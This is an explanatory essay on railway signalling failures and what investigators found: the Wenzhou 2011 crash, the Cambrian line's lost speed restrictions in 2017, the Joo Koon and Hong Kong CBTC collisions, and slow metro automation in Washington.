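D3115 then entered the section with the unnoticed fault, and its ATP stopped it safely. The same failure made the track under the train appear empty on the dispatcher's display. He Li tried to override the ATP, but it took him more than seven minutes to get the train moving again.

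During those minutes the dispatcher sent D301 out of Yongjia as normal. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, he believed the track circuits ahead were working well enough to keep two trains apart. Sending a second train into the stretch was not unusual in itself. The stretch was about 15 km long and contained a series of track circuits, and the signalling should have held D301 behind D3115.

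He had confirmed the state of the equipment at Yongjia and Wenzhou South, and had asked through train D3212, which had just run from Wenzhou South to Yongjia, about the track circuits. But D3212 was going the opposite way to D301 and would normally have used the other track on a double-track line, so its trip was weak evidence about the circuits ahead of D301.

The empty display should have looked suspicious. Even at 250 km/h, the line's top speed, a train needs nearly four minutes to cover 15 km. At 20 km/h, it covers about 2.3 km in seven minutes. D3115 had entered the stretch under a warning that it might have to crawl, and it had not arrived at Wenzhou South. The most likely reason the screen showed no train in between was a fault in its data. The warning about red lights applied equally to D301, since nobody had reported the repairs, but the dispatcher did not pass it on to D301's driver.

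He had little time to work this out. Between sending off the two trains, he checked other stations along the line, rechecked Wenzhou South, and received and dispatched eight other trains. He was on a 12-hour shift and had to spend much of it watching a screen. Li and colleagues also cite his trust in the equipment, which he believed to be fail-safe, and the lack of a proper failure alarm. Cai and Wu criticise the design for showing staff very little when data collection failed.

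Responsibility was also unclear. Because of the fault, the railway had switched to an abnormal mode in which the dispatcher gave instructions and the operator at Wenzhou South controlled the equipment and trains in the station's area. The rules put D3115's driver under both of them in the failed section. According to Li and colleagues, he assumed he answered to the dispatcher, although the station operator was responsible for that part of the track.

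### The calls that did not connect

While D3115 stood still, its driver called the dispatcher six times and the station operator called him three times, but none of the calls connected. *Wenzhou's Black Box* gives the fault that disabled the LKD2-T1 as the likely reason, and the New Yorker article also attributes the loss of communication to the blown fuse. The cause is uncertain, however, because the lightning may have damaged the radio link separately.

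He Li knew where his train was, and a call from him could have corrected the display. But the storm that disabled train detection had also disabled the radio, perhaps through the same fuse, so the radio was not an independent channel. The failed calls were still useful information, because a train that has entered a section with known faults, does not appear on the screen and cannot be reached by radio is a good reason to hold the next one. Han reports that staff in both Shanghai and Wenzhou failed to warn D301's driver in time that D3115 was ahead.

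### The last minute and its reconstruction

D3115 started moving again at about 8:29 pm. When it reached the next track circuit, which was working, it appeared on the dispatchers' display, and they saw that D301 was close behind. One of them radioed D301's driver, Pan Yiheng: "Your zone has a train." Less than half a minute later, at 8:30:05, D301 hit D3115 at 99 km/h with its emergency brakes on, killing Pan and others.

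Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the 7/23 train accident using computer reconstruction simulation*, rebuilt the movements of both trains with a cellular automaton, a model that divides the line into small cells and moves each train from cell to cell by fixed rules. They based acceleration and braking on average forces at different speeds, and made the simulated trains respond to the events of that evening in order. In the reconstruction, D301 followed illogical track codes indicating that the train ahead had disappeared, which agrees with the official report.

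They also calculated that emergency braking could have prevented the collision only if it had begun more than about 555 metres away. A train at 99 km/h covers that distance in 20 seconds, and D301 had been going faster before it braked. The dispatchers therefore warned Pan close to the last moment when a warning could have helped, and in the recorded part of the warning they asked him to pay attention rather than ordering him to stop.

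Zhou and colleagues conclude that advanced automatic control must not make drivers less alert, particularly in bad weather, when equipment is more likely to fail. This is sensible general advice, but it explains little about D301. The braking distance does not show that Pan could have seen D3115 from 555 metres away, at night and in a storm. His signals allowed him to proceed, and nobody had told him about the red lights or the train ahead. The official report did not implicate either driver. If the dispatcher had told Pan to run on sight, as he had told He Li, Pan would have had a reason to look out and would have been going slowly enough for it to work.

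### Blame and remedies

The official report held 54 people responsible, including a former railway minister. Li and colleagues list 112 causal factors (64 concerning individual errors, 23 supervision and 25 organisations) and propose 76 countermeasures. The list helps find gaps, such as the overlapping authority over D3115, but the totals do not show which causes mattered most. Most of the individual errors that night became dangerous because the equipment showed an occupied section as clear.

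The day after the collision, the railways minister ordered a two-month safety check. *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011) reports that an executive meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, decided on 10 August 2011 to lower the speed of high-speed trains. Slower trains need less distance to stop, which gives drivers and dispatchers more time, but lowering the speed does not correct a signal that wrongly shows green. D301 was already running well below the line's limit because of the storm.

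Cai and Wu proposed a second source of train positions. Each locomotive would report its location by satellite positioning, and a computer separate from the signalling would predict collisions and warn the control centre. Their sample warning screen shows D301 four kilometres behind D3115, with two minutes left before impact. This system would not have depended on the LKD2-T1's fuse or stored data, but it would still have needed a working radio link, and satellite signals do not reach trains in tunnels. Cai and Wu list lost and false warnings among its risks.

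## Cambrian line, 2017: a display that showed speed limits the trains never received

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without receiving any of the temporary speed restrictions in force there. One of them went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The signallers had to check the signalling, but their screen was showing old data, with every restriction still listed as loaded. At Wenzhou, the signalling itself had acted on old data. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces the missing restrictions and the false display to the same piece of software.

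### A restart at the end of the day

Signallers at Machynlleth control the line, which has had no lineside signals since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority by radio, which is permission to run along a certain stretch of track and includes the speed limits for it. A screen in the cab shows the driver the current limit, and the train's ATP enforces it.

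Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force that October, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. A distance that takes a train 16 seconds at 30 km/h takes only 6 seconds at 80 km/h.

Signallers entered these temporary restrictions at a terminal, and a server called GEST sent them to the radio block centre. The radio block centre kept them in volatile memory, which a restart erases, so GEST had to send them again each time. The permanent speed limits were in memory that survives a restart.

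The radio block centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to conflicts its programmers had not foreseen. One such restart occurred just after 11 pm on 19 October, when a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already released and that now belonged to another train. The procedure then required signallers to compare the restrictions on the terminal with a printed list kept beside it and, if they matched, to click a button that unlocked the radio block centre. The terminal showed all seven restrictions, and normal working resumed at about 11:19 pm.

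The radio block centre held no temporary restrictions. The next morning, three trains passed over the affected line without complaint from their drivers. The fourth, the 8:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, went through the restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 10:02. Its driver then reported a fault in the information on the cab display, and a technician found that no train was receiving the restrictions. Staff reverted to a degraded mode that used spoken and written instructions, and did not restore normal working until 3:50 pm.

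### One server on both paths

The terminal uploaded speed restrictions to the radio block centre through the GEST server. The radio block centre reported its stored restrictions to the terminal, for display, through the same server.

An appendix to RAIB's report describes three threads (parts of a program that run alongside each other) in the GEST software. One exchanged data with the terminal and another with the radio block centre. The third, the "Operation thread", moved data between these two and compared the restrictions held by the radio block centre with those the signallers had entered. The terminal marked each restriction with a green flag if the two agreed and a red flag if they did not.

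If the Operation thread stopped, both data paths failed. After a restart, the radio block centre received no restrictions and operated as if there were none. The thread was designed to send data to the terminal only when something had changed, so the terminal could not distinguish a stopped thread from a lack of changes. It kept showing the green flags from before the restart. The unlock button should have stayed inactive if the data did not match, but it became active as usual.

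No alarm sounded because nothing monitored the Operation thread. The two outer threads sent a message over their external links every half second, and a "watchdog" alarm would have reported a broken link, but both links were working. The thread that received the radio block centre's reports was still running, so the correct information, that no restrictions were loaded, probably reached the server's memory.

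### Why the thread stopped

GEST kept a backup of the restrictions in a commercial database, with two entries for each restriction. The entry for the terminal gave the restriction's distance in kilometres along the line, and the entry for the radio block centre gave its distance from a group of transponders between the rails. Both entries had the same identity, such as "TSR01".

One GEST server was active and a second was on standby. If the active server reset, the standby took over, and its Operation thread read the database and matched the entries by identity. After the incident, the supplier built a replica of the system in France. Tests on it showed that if one corrupted identity left an entry without a match, the Operation thread stopped with the message "unknown exception".

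RAIB's explanation therefore requires three events in order: an identity was corrupted, a server reset stopped the thread, and the radio block centre restarted. Until the restart, trains would still have received the correct restrictions, and could have continued to receive them indefinitely. Any attempt to edit a restriction would have produced an error message, but signallers had little reason to edit these seven, which dated from 2014 to 2016.

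There were two other signs of the fault. The "unknown exception" message would have appeared briefly on a screen in the equipment room, where nobody normally worked, and neither the signallers' training nor the user manual explained it. With the thread stopped, the flags would also have come back green all at once, whereas in a normal restart they turn red, disappear and come back green one by one. Nobody had told signallers to watch for this difference.

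RAIB considers database corruption only probable, because staff deleted the database and overwrote the event log while restoring the service. But the tests they improvised that day provided good evidence for it. With the original server back in control and the radio block centre restarted, the terminal showed green flags while a test train received no restrictions. The standby server then copied the original's database and displayed "unknown exception" when staff reset it. The original server restarted successfully after they cleared its database. Because the fault appeared on the standby server after it copied the data, a fault confined to one machine is an unlikely explanation.

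The standby server gave no protection against such a fault, because it copied the active server's database every five seconds. The cause of the corruption remains unknown, but RAIB lists as possibilities a mistake by staff working in the database, a read or write error, and a fault in the storage hardware. All the restrictions had loaded correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September.

### The signallers' check

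The European specification required the system to enforce speed limits to safety integrity level 4, with no exemption for temporary ones. GEST was designed only to level 2. *Redefining rail systems verification and validation* (Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas, 2022) includes a table in which level 2 corresponds to between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. Level 4 is a hundred times stricter. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

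Let *U* be a failed upload and *D* a display that wrongly shows success. Trains run without their restrictions when both happen, and the probability of this is

P(*U* and *D*) = P(*U*) × P(*D* | *U*)

Suppose that *U* and *D* each happen once in 1,000 restarts. If they are independent, they coincide once in a million restarts, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If one fault always causes both, P(*D* | *U*) is 1 and they coincide once in 1,000 restarts, or about once in 90 years. These numbers are only illustrative, and Bearfield and colleagues note that nobody has clearly proven a link between following the standard for a given level and the failure rate that software achieves. Whatever the numbers, the check gave no protection against a stopped Operation thread, however carefully a signaller carried it out.

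The printed list was independent of the server, but it recorded only which restrictions should be in force. The terminal was the signallers' only way to check which restrictions the radio block centre held, and it was not an independent channel.

The design documents came close to preventing this. The hazard log required the displayed data always to agree with the data from the radio block centre. The system requirements said that the radio block centre must send its restrictions repeatedly and that the screen must be updated from them. Ansaldo's engineers in France left out the last of these when they wrote the software requirements. Neither document stated that the display needed its own data path. Engineers in Spain then developed the software, and RAIB thinks they probably did not know that separate paths were needed. The test of the terminal did not cover a stopped thread.

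RAIB concludes that separate paths, or a monitor on the Operation thread, would have prevented the incident. Bearfield and colleagues warn, however, that supposedly diverse channels can still share a fault, because the teams building them may work from the same specification and assumptions.

### What drivers no longer had

On British lines with conventional signalling, trackside signs mark temporary speed restrictions and magnets between the rails set off a warning in the cab. Drivers also read about the restrictions in weekly notices and must report any missing sign. The Cambrian lines had no such signs, because the cab display was supposed to show the restrictions. The restart would not have affected a sign, which would have reminded each driver of the limit where it applied.

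The weekly notices were also independent of GEST. Drivers still had to read them and report any restriction missing from the display, but this depended on remembering a notice while looking at a screen that showed a higher limit. Three drivers reported nothing, and the fourth reported the problem only after going through a restriction. RAIB suggests that staff rely so heavily on the displayed speed that it may override what they remember.

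RAIB reminded drivers to report such inconsistencies promptly. It made no formal recommendation about the notices because the system was supposed to enforce temporary speed restrictions to level 4 without relying on drivers' memories. That would be reasonable if the system had reached level 4, but it did not, which left drivers' memories as the last protection.

The restrictions had also been classed as temporary for far longer than the six months that industry standards normally allow. Network Rail, which owns the line, had not made them permanent because it planned to close or upgrade the crossings where it could. If the restrictions had been permanent, they would have been in the memory that survives a restart.

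### A safety case borrowed from a French railway

Ansaldo had adapted GEST from software used on the Madrid to Lerida high-speed line, for both the Cambrian lines and a French high-speed line, the LGV Est. Much of the Cambrian safety case, the documented argument that the system was safe, came from the French project. In its safety report, Ansaldo stated that the French product met its safety requirements but did not mention that the French design was unfinished and could still change.

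Ansaldo did change the design for the French line, where track maintenance staff enter temporary restrictions at a terminal away from the signallers' control centre. With volatile memory, signallers would have had to ask them to check the restrictions and unlock the radio block centre after every restart. To avoid this, Ansaldo reconfigured the radio block centre to keep the restrictions through a restart. It did so for convenience, but the change also removed the weakness that later affected the Cambrian line. Ansaldo could have made the same change there, even after the line was in service, but considered it unnecessary because signallers were checking the screen.

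The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, nearly uncovered the problem. It raised an observation in its most serious category because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST. Ansaldo replied that no separate safety case for the product existed, because the French state railway, SNCF, had not required one. Instead, it supplied SNCF's review of the whole French signalling system. SNCF had raised five issues about GEST in that review, all since closed, and the assessor accepted the review and closed its own observation. SNCF had carried out the review before the change of memory. The Cambrian system was fully commissioned in March 2011, before the French line's first commissioning in December 2013, according to Hitachi's account in Stewart (2020).

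RAIB thinks a rigorous safety case for GEST as a product would probably have exposed the fault, because it would have had to state the conditions under which GEST was safe, including how it connected to other equipment. But Ansaldo had identified the danger of a wrong display in its hazard analysis and still missed the shared thread, so a safety case would have helped only if someone had examined the software's structure.

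Network Rail could have done so as the customer. Under European standards, it was expected to help draw up the requirements, and it had reviewed and accepted the safety case. It was new to this technology and had hired experienced contractors and set up expert review groups. Neither those groups nor the independent assessor had the task of critically examining the GEST requirements. In a statement published with the report, RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said it can be hard to know how such "black boxes" work, particularly when they come from another application.

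### The recommendations and the repair

After the incident, Network Rail first required staff to enter all restrictions by hand after a restart and verify them with a test train. It later replaced this procedure with a second, manual restart, after which staff checked the upload and verified it with a data logger connected to the system's internal data lines. Maintenance staff also checked every day that trains were receiving the restrictions. A software update in March 2019 removed the cause of the type of restart that occurred in October 2017.

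RAIB made five recommendations, and the rail regulator reported on them in four letters signed by Oliver Stewart.

| No. | Addressed to | Recommendation | Status in the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network Rail | A mandatory safety procedure for customers buying or modifying high-integrity software | Ongoing in 2020, closed in March 2023 |
| 2 | Hitachi | A review of its safety processes for such software | Implemented by December 2020 |
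| 3 | Network Rail | Better recording and sharing of lessons from software failures | Ongoing in 2020, closed in March 2024 |
| 4 | Network Rail and Hitachi | A procedure for saving data needed to investigate failures on the Cambrian lines | Ongoing in 2020, implemented by May 2021 |
| 5 | Hitachi | A technical solution, to level 4, that ensures correct restrictions after a restart | Ongoing in 2020, closed in March 2024 |

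To address the first recommendation, the rail industry's standards body, RSSB, published *Client safety assurance of high integrity software-based systems for railway applications* in September 2022, replacing a 2017 guidance note. According to Stewart (2023), Network Rail's licence requires it to follow the new standard or an equivalent.

The published evidence for the second is thinner. Hitachi first replied that its processes had already improved enough. The regulator then asked how it recorded safety analysis of degraded modes and used it to prevent errors. Hitachi referred to its previous answer, which described its general procedures. The regulator nevertheless accepted that Hitachi had dealt with its questions.

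To meet the third recommendation, RSSB built a library of case studies, mainly from outside the railway. The fourth recommendation led to an instruction telling staff that, after a wrong-side failure, they must extract data before restarting systems (Stewart, 2021).

Hitachi met the fifth by changing the radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions through a restart. It planned to use a later French version of GEST for the restrictions and keep the old Cambrian version, on separate servers, for information about trains. The regulator authorised the upgraded radio block centre by letter on 5 May 2022, four and a half years after the incident (ORR, 2022). The line thus received the design change that the French project had made years earlier, and although Hitachi was again reusing a product from another railway, this one had a service record.

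The change removes the need for an upload after a restart, but it does not by itself make the signallers' screen an independent channel. Network Rail's tests of the new system showed that the 2017 failure could not recur in the same way. However, testing cannot fully guarantee how software will behave, so the case for the software's integrity rests mainly on compliance with development standards (Stewart, 2024).

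The high-speed line from London to the Channel Tunnel, whose control system also came from Ansaldo, already handled restarts differently. Its operator told the regulator that the trackside signalling computers store the restrictions. When the control system restarts, it reads the restrictions back from those computers to rebuild its display.

RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) still listed the third and fifth recommendations as open, but the 2024 letter closed both. RAIB's June list of recommendations that were still open or that closed during 2025 includes none from the Cambrian investigation (RAIB, 2026).

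## Singapore, 2017, and Hong Kong, 2019: collisions while signalling was being replaced

Singapore and Hong Kong each had a train collision while replacing old signalling with CBTC, in which trains report their own position by radio. Both were installing SelTrac, a CBTC product from the French company Thales. On 15 November 2017, a train in Singapore ran into the one in front at Joo Koon station during the morning rush. On 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station in Hong Kong during a night-time drill without passengers. In both cases, the equipment that had taken over control of the trains had wrong or incomplete data.

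### One line, two signalling systems

In 2017 most of Singapore's East-West Line still used its old signalling, which kept trains apart in fixed blocks. A new stretch at the western end, the Tuas West Extension, had only CBTC. According to Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision*, which draws on two press conferences held after the accident, every train carried both sets of equipment and switched over at Pioneer, the station before Joo Koon. East of Pioneer, the old signalling controlled the trains while CBTC only tracked them, in "shadow mode".

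Shadow mode lets engineers watch a new system on a busy line at little risk, because errors in its data do not affect the trains as long as the data does not reach equipment that is in control. The CBTC equipment in shadow mode was isolated from the CBTC equipment that controlled trains on the extension until two days before the collision, when Thales connected them. After that, a false record made in shadow mode could stay with a train when CBTC took control of it.

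### How a six-car train became a three-car train

CBTC software placed what the authorities called a "bubble" around each train to keep others at a safe distance. There were two layers. The normal bubble relied on data from the train's own equipment, which included a controller at each end. The second, called the Non-Communicating Obstruction, was for trains whose equipment was not reporting properly. While it was active, the train could move only in restricted manual mode, with the driver in control and a speed limit of 18 km/h.

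At 5:38 am on the day of the collision, a six-car train left its depot with a fault in its CBTC equipment. The connection between its two controllers had probably failed, and CBTC recorded the train as having three cars. The second bubble should still have protected it. But near Clementi station the train passed a set of points with a circuit not yet modified for CBTC, and the circuit's signal cancelled that bubble.

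On the day of the collision, Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) blamed a "faulty signalling circuit", according to Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*. Torque, a motoring magazine, reported that the LTA later described the circuit as incompatible with CBTC. The difference matters because a circuit can work properly for the old signalling and still give the new system a false input. The LTA's first statement also said the train was recorded as three cars long because it had lost its bubble, not because of the earlier fault on the train. Both explanations can be true if the fault halved the recorded length and the second bubble made the error harmless until the train reached Clementi.

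The train then carried passengers to the eastern end of the line and back. Giam pointed out in *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers* that both bubbles had disappeared long before the collision. Their loss made no difference for most of that time because the old signalling was keeping trains apart. The driver had no reason to notice, since the CBTC instruments were not visible on that part of the line.

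At Pioneer, CBTC took control, and the train could move only in restricted manual mode. The driver reported this immediately. Following procedure, staff planned to let the passengers off at Joo Koon and send the train back to the depot.

### Why the second train stopped and then moved

The faulty train reached Joo Koon at 8:18 am. Staff had to open the platform doors with a manual switch, which also applied track circuit protection, marking the whole platform track as occupied. At 8:19, the next train, running automatically with 517 passengers, stopped correctly 36 metres behind the first.

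This stop depended on the platform doors being open, although anyone watching would have taken it as evidence that CBTC had detected the first train properly. When the driver of the first train closed the doors at 8:20, the track circuit protection ended so that the empty train could leave. CBTC then had only its own record of that train, which listed it as three cars shorter than it was.

The size of the error depends on the length of a car. If each car was about 23 metres long, the real train measured 138 metres and the recorded one 69. The second train moved forward, so the missing half must have been the rear half. In the CBTC data, the distance to the train in front was therefore

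36 + (3 × 23) = 105 metres

CBTC would have kept a safety margin behind the first train's recorded rear. But unless that margin was longer than the three missing cars, or 69 metres, the second train was allowed to run past the first train's actual rear. The second train started automatically and hit the first at about 16 km/h.

Singapore's transport minister reported that 37 people were injured, including four employees of the operator, SMRT (Khaw, 2018, *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). All left hospital within a week.

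### What the staff knew, and the repairs

Drivers and controllers were taught that a train under active CBTC would always have at least one bubble. Khaw (2018), in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, confirmed that they did not know the protection could be lost. If they had known, he said, the driver of the second train could have switched to restricted manual mode while it was stationary, or kept it stationary with the emergency stop button. The train's logs showed that the driver did not manage to apply the emergency brakes in time. A train that accelerates steadily from rest to 16 km/h over 36 metres takes about 16 seconds, and the driver would have spent part of that time realising that the movement was wrong.

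Khaw called the collision an isolated case. The failures had to occur in a specific order, which Thales had not anticipated and had never seen on any other railway. But the lack of a precedent in Singapore is weak evidence that the sequence was rare, because the two parts of the CBTC system had been connected for only two days. Any train taking the same route out of the depot would have passed the unmodified circuit, so the only unusual part of the sequence was the fault on the train.

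Thales modified the circuit and changed the software so that it would no longer remove a bubble inadvertently. The company also agreed to set up a simulation laboratory in Singapore, where the LTA and SMRT could test software under local conditions before using it on the line. In July 2018 the LTA stated in *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents* that SMRT's actions had not caused the collision.

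The authorities also separated the extension from the rest of the line. From 20 November 2017, passengers had to take a bus between Joo Koon and the next station, Gul Circle. They first expected this to last about a month but soon extended it to the middle of 2018. Through trains returned fully on 27 May 2018, when weekday trials of CBTC began on the rest of the line. Separation inconvenienced passengers, but it gave broader protection than the new software, which dealt with a sequence that engineers now understood. By removing the switch-over, separation also prevented any other dangerous sequence that could have arisen from it.

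### Hong Kong's third computer

In 2015, Hong Kong's metro operator, MTR Corporation, ordered new signalling for seven lines from a joint venture of two French companies, Thales and Alstom. The Tsuen Wan line was to get it first. The fullest account of the collision on that line is *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), which regulates railway safety.

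Three computers, A, B and C, could control the trains between Central and Sham Shui Po, one at a time. A was normally in control. B was on "hot standby", meaning it always held the same data as A and could replace it immediately. C was on "warm standby" and received only some of the data from the computer in control, every tenth of a second.

The omission was deliberate, because bad data that disabled A might also disable B, and a complete copy would then disable C too. The Cambrian line's standby server, which copied the active server's database, had this weakness. In Hong Kong, the computer in control withheld six kinds of data from C, including data on points, signals and "conflict zones". C had to create this data itself after taking over.

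A conflict zone is a piece of track, such as a crossover between two tracks, where the paths of two trains can meet. The signalling must let in only one train at a time. C was supposed to rebuild its data on these zones by combining live information from trackside equipment, such as which trains were using a zone, with fixed information in its own database, such as the identity of each zone. A programming change in July 2017 had introduced an error, and the routine that combined the two sources did not run when C took over. The crossover at Central was therefore missing from C's list of conflict zones.

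On the night of the collision, MTR Corporation was using 34 trains to simulate a rush hour in which A and B had both failed. At 2:44 am, one train was leaving Central over the crossover at 31 km/h when another, arriving at 19 km/h, ran into it. The driver of the arriving train pressed the emergency stop button too late to prevent the collision. The impact damaged three cars of the departing train and derailed part of the arriving one. Both drivers went to hospital and were discharged the same day.

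C's software failed because it treated missing conflict zone data as if there were no zones to protect. A rule that allows only one train into each listed conflict zone has no effect on a zone that is not on the list. Tang (2019), in *18 March 2019 TWL MTR crash report*, summarises the findings of MTR Corporation's own investigation panel, which identified three errors by the contractor. The contractor's development documents did not clearly state that C would not receive conflict zone data. C then failed to recreate the data, and the software did not stop C from taking control without the data.

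Correcting the third error would have given the broadest protection, because blocking the takeover would have worked whatever the reason for the missing data. C's database already contained the identity of each zone, so the software could have checked the rebuilt list against it and prevented C from taking control if a zone was missing. The trains would then have stopped, causing a delay but no collision.

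The trains would presumably also have stopped if A and B had failed together and there had been no C. C was there to keep them running in that rare case, so an error in it could turn a right-side failure into a wrong-side one. Felix Schmid, a signalling expert from the University of Birmingham who advised EMSD, found that MTR Corporation had specifically asked for the third computer to meet its strict availability target. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that also advised EMSD, found that nobody had clearly shown the need for it or its benefit.

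### Why the tests missed the error

The joint venture had been testing trains on the line since late 2016. In slides presented to legislators on 1 February, six weeks before the collision, MTR Corporation (2019) reported more than 10,000 km of train runs and more than 10,000 software tests. Those totals are weak evidence about C, which took control only when A and B had both failed.

According to EMSD, neither the factory tests nor the tests on the line included a full simulation of conflicting routes after a switch to C. The design documents listed other data that C would not receive, such as data on route requests and movement authorities, but did not mention conflict zones. Engineers who based their tests on those documents had no reason to check whether C had rebuilt the zones. Further software checks between October 2018 and early March 2019 also missed the error.

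A simulation could have found the fault before the collision. Investigators later ran the same software through the same events on simulators in Hong Kong and at Thales's development centre in Toronto, and the simulated trains collided too. Nobody had used the simulators to test this situation before running real trains in it.

The independent safety assessor, Arthur D Little, had given more general warnings. In October 2018 it told MTR Corporation that weaknesses in the contractor's safety assurance could lead to an accident. In February 2019, and again on 5 March, it said it did not believe the system fully met recognised standards. Engineers were still finding potentially unsafe anomalies in the core software after its safety certification, and the assessor considered the resulting risk unacceptably high. MTR Corporation postponed the start of passenger service by six months but continued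 the drills.

EMSD's advisers disagreed about how clear a warning this was. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert at Imperial College, noted that nobody had told the project's leaders that further tests would be unacceptably risky, and that eight earlier drills had caused no problems. TPD System Asia was more critical, finding that schedule and commercial pressures had driven the testing and that staff had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for authorisation to hold the drill. The assessor was responsible for judging whether the system was ready for passengers, but not clearly for judging whether it was ready for tests with many trains.

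The eight earlier drills are weak evidence of safety. In EMSD's list, most concerned other problems, such as power failures, broken points and the rescue of a stranded train, and two simulated unspecified signalling failures. Only the ninth drill is listed as a failure of the computers that controlled the trains. Smith makes the more general point that engineers cannot test complex software for every possible event, which is a good reason to introduce trains gradually. The same switch to C would have been much safer with two trains and staff watching the crossover than with 34 trains.

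MTR Corporation's panel concentrated on the contractor's mistakes. EMSD accepted the panel's explanation of the cause but said that MTR Corporation should have avoided relying too much on the contractor, especially with a non-standard design. EMSD added in its full report that the panel had not discussed how MTR Corporation's own project team supervised the work.

### How the two collisions differed

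Within days of the Hong Kong collision, the South China Morning Post's *Signalling system blamed for Hong Kong MTR collision* pointed out that Singapore had used the same SelTrac product at Joo Koon. A member of Singapore's parliament then asked what the authorities had done to make sure SelTrac was safe. In *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, Khaw (2019) said that suppliers adapt SelTrac to each metro. He said press reports had linked the Hong Kong collision to a backup arrangement designed for the Tsuen Wan line, and that no line in Singapore used that arrangement. He added that the Joo Koon collision had resulted from running old and new signalling on the same line, which he understood was not the case in Hong Kong.

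Khaw gave this answer in May 2019, before the Hong Kong investigations were complete, and avoided speculating about the cause. EMSD's July report supported both his points. The old signalling was isolated during the drill, and the new system controlled all the equipment on the trains and beside the track. The Singapore failure began with an interaction between an old circuit and new software, whereas the Hong Kong data was lost entirely within the new system.

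The remedies therefore differ too. Modifying old circuits would not have restored the missing conflict zone at Central, and removing a third computer would not have corrected the train's length at Joo Koon. Khaw also said that an accident like Joo Koon could not happen again, because the East-West Line and the connected North-South Line now ran entirely on CBTC. His claim is reasonable for the switch-over, but it does not cover faults within CBTC, such as the one in Hong Kong.

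The data faults also differed. In Singapore, CBTC recorded a train as having three cars instead of six. All trains on the line had six cars, so a simple comparison with the known length would have revealed the error. In Hong Kong, the whole record was missing, so detecting the fault would have required a check that every expected record was present.

But each error caused a collision only after the equipment that had been keeping the trains apart handed over to equipment with worse data. The three-car record did no harm while the old signalling controlled the train, and the programming error of July 2017 did no harm while A or B was in control. Checking the incoming equipment's data at handover, against the known length of the train or the known list of crossovers, could have prevented either accident.

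### Hong Kong's signalling project up to 2026

MTR Corporation suspended train tests of the new signalling after the collision, and the contractor replaced the team that had designed and developed the software. By April 2021 the new team was still working through the software and its requirements. *Progress Update on Upgrading Signalling System for Railway Lines* (2021), a paper from MTR Corporation to Hong Kong's Legislative Council, described the work as about as complex as creating the software again.

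The government decided that the Tsuen Wan line would start passenger service with A and B only, according to the Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021). The government left open whether to add C later. In November 2022 the company changed its approach again and adopted a standardised design that had long worked elsewhere, adapted to local conditions. Its operations director, Tony Lee, said the previous plan had proved slower and more complex than expected, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022).

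Staff resumed testing in stages, starting with simulations and then, from late 2023, running trains inside the depot. On 6 June 2024, more than five years after the collision, tests restarted on the line with one train on part of the route. MTR Corporation's *New Signalling System for MTR Tsuen Wan Line Begins On-site Train Test* (2024) set out a plan to add trains gradually and extend the tests to the full line. Over the next 18 months, every train on the line ran at least 200 km under the new system, in tests that included simulated rush hours.

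The new signalling entered passenger service on 15 March 2026, replacing a system from 1996. On the first day, some trains stopped slightly out of position and their drivers had to realign them with the platform doors. RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026) reported that about 200 staff were on hand and that MTR Corporation could return to the old signalling if necessary.

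MTR Corporation had planned to start using the new signalling on the Tsuen Wan line in May 2018. By the time of the collision it had postponed this four times, most recently to late 2019, and expected to finish all seven lines in 2026, according to EMSD. As of March 2026, it planned to convert one urban line a year, starting with the Island line in 2027, and to finish the four urban lines by 2029, according to The Standard's *MTR completes Tsuen Wan Line new signalling system switch services unaffected*. The project was partly meant to raise the capacity of the seven lines by about 10 percent, but the company had no plans to run trains more often on the Tsuen Wan line because it considered the existing service frequent enough to meet demand (RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026)).

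## Why working metro lines are automated slowly: Washington, Paris and New York

Washington's Metrorail opened in 1976 with automatic train operation (ATO), turned it off after the Fort Totten collision in 2009 and did not restore it on every line until 15 June 2025. Paris made two of its busiest old lines driverless while passengers kept using them. New York signed its first big contract for CBTC in 1999, and most of its subway still runs on older signalling. All three cities had to change equipment on lines that carried passengers every day. They spent some of the time producing evidence about safety, but much of it waiting for money, trains or agreement, or redoing work.

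### What switching off ATO left in place

After the collision, drivers operated every Metrorail train manually. This removed only part of the risk, because ATP works the same way in manual and automatic mode. Preventing the track circuits from missing trains required new equipment.

Randy Clarke, the head of Metrorail's operator, WMATA, similarly told the Associated Press that the Fort Totten fault had nothing to do with ATO, but that the crash had "paralyzed" plans for further automation for years (*Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, ABC News, 2026). He is right that the fault was not in ATO, although ATO had started train 112 moving.

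WMATA first replaced the track circuit modules on the Red Line. On 13 April 2015 it returned that line's eight-car trains to ATO, leaving six-car trains in manual mode until a software upgrade. It expected the other lines to follow in late 2017, according to Mass Transit's *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015). The other lines did not follow, and the Red Line went back to manual driving. In 2019, NBC Washington's *No Timetable to Return to Automated Operation 10 Years After Metro Crash* reported that WMATA was in no rush to restore ATO.

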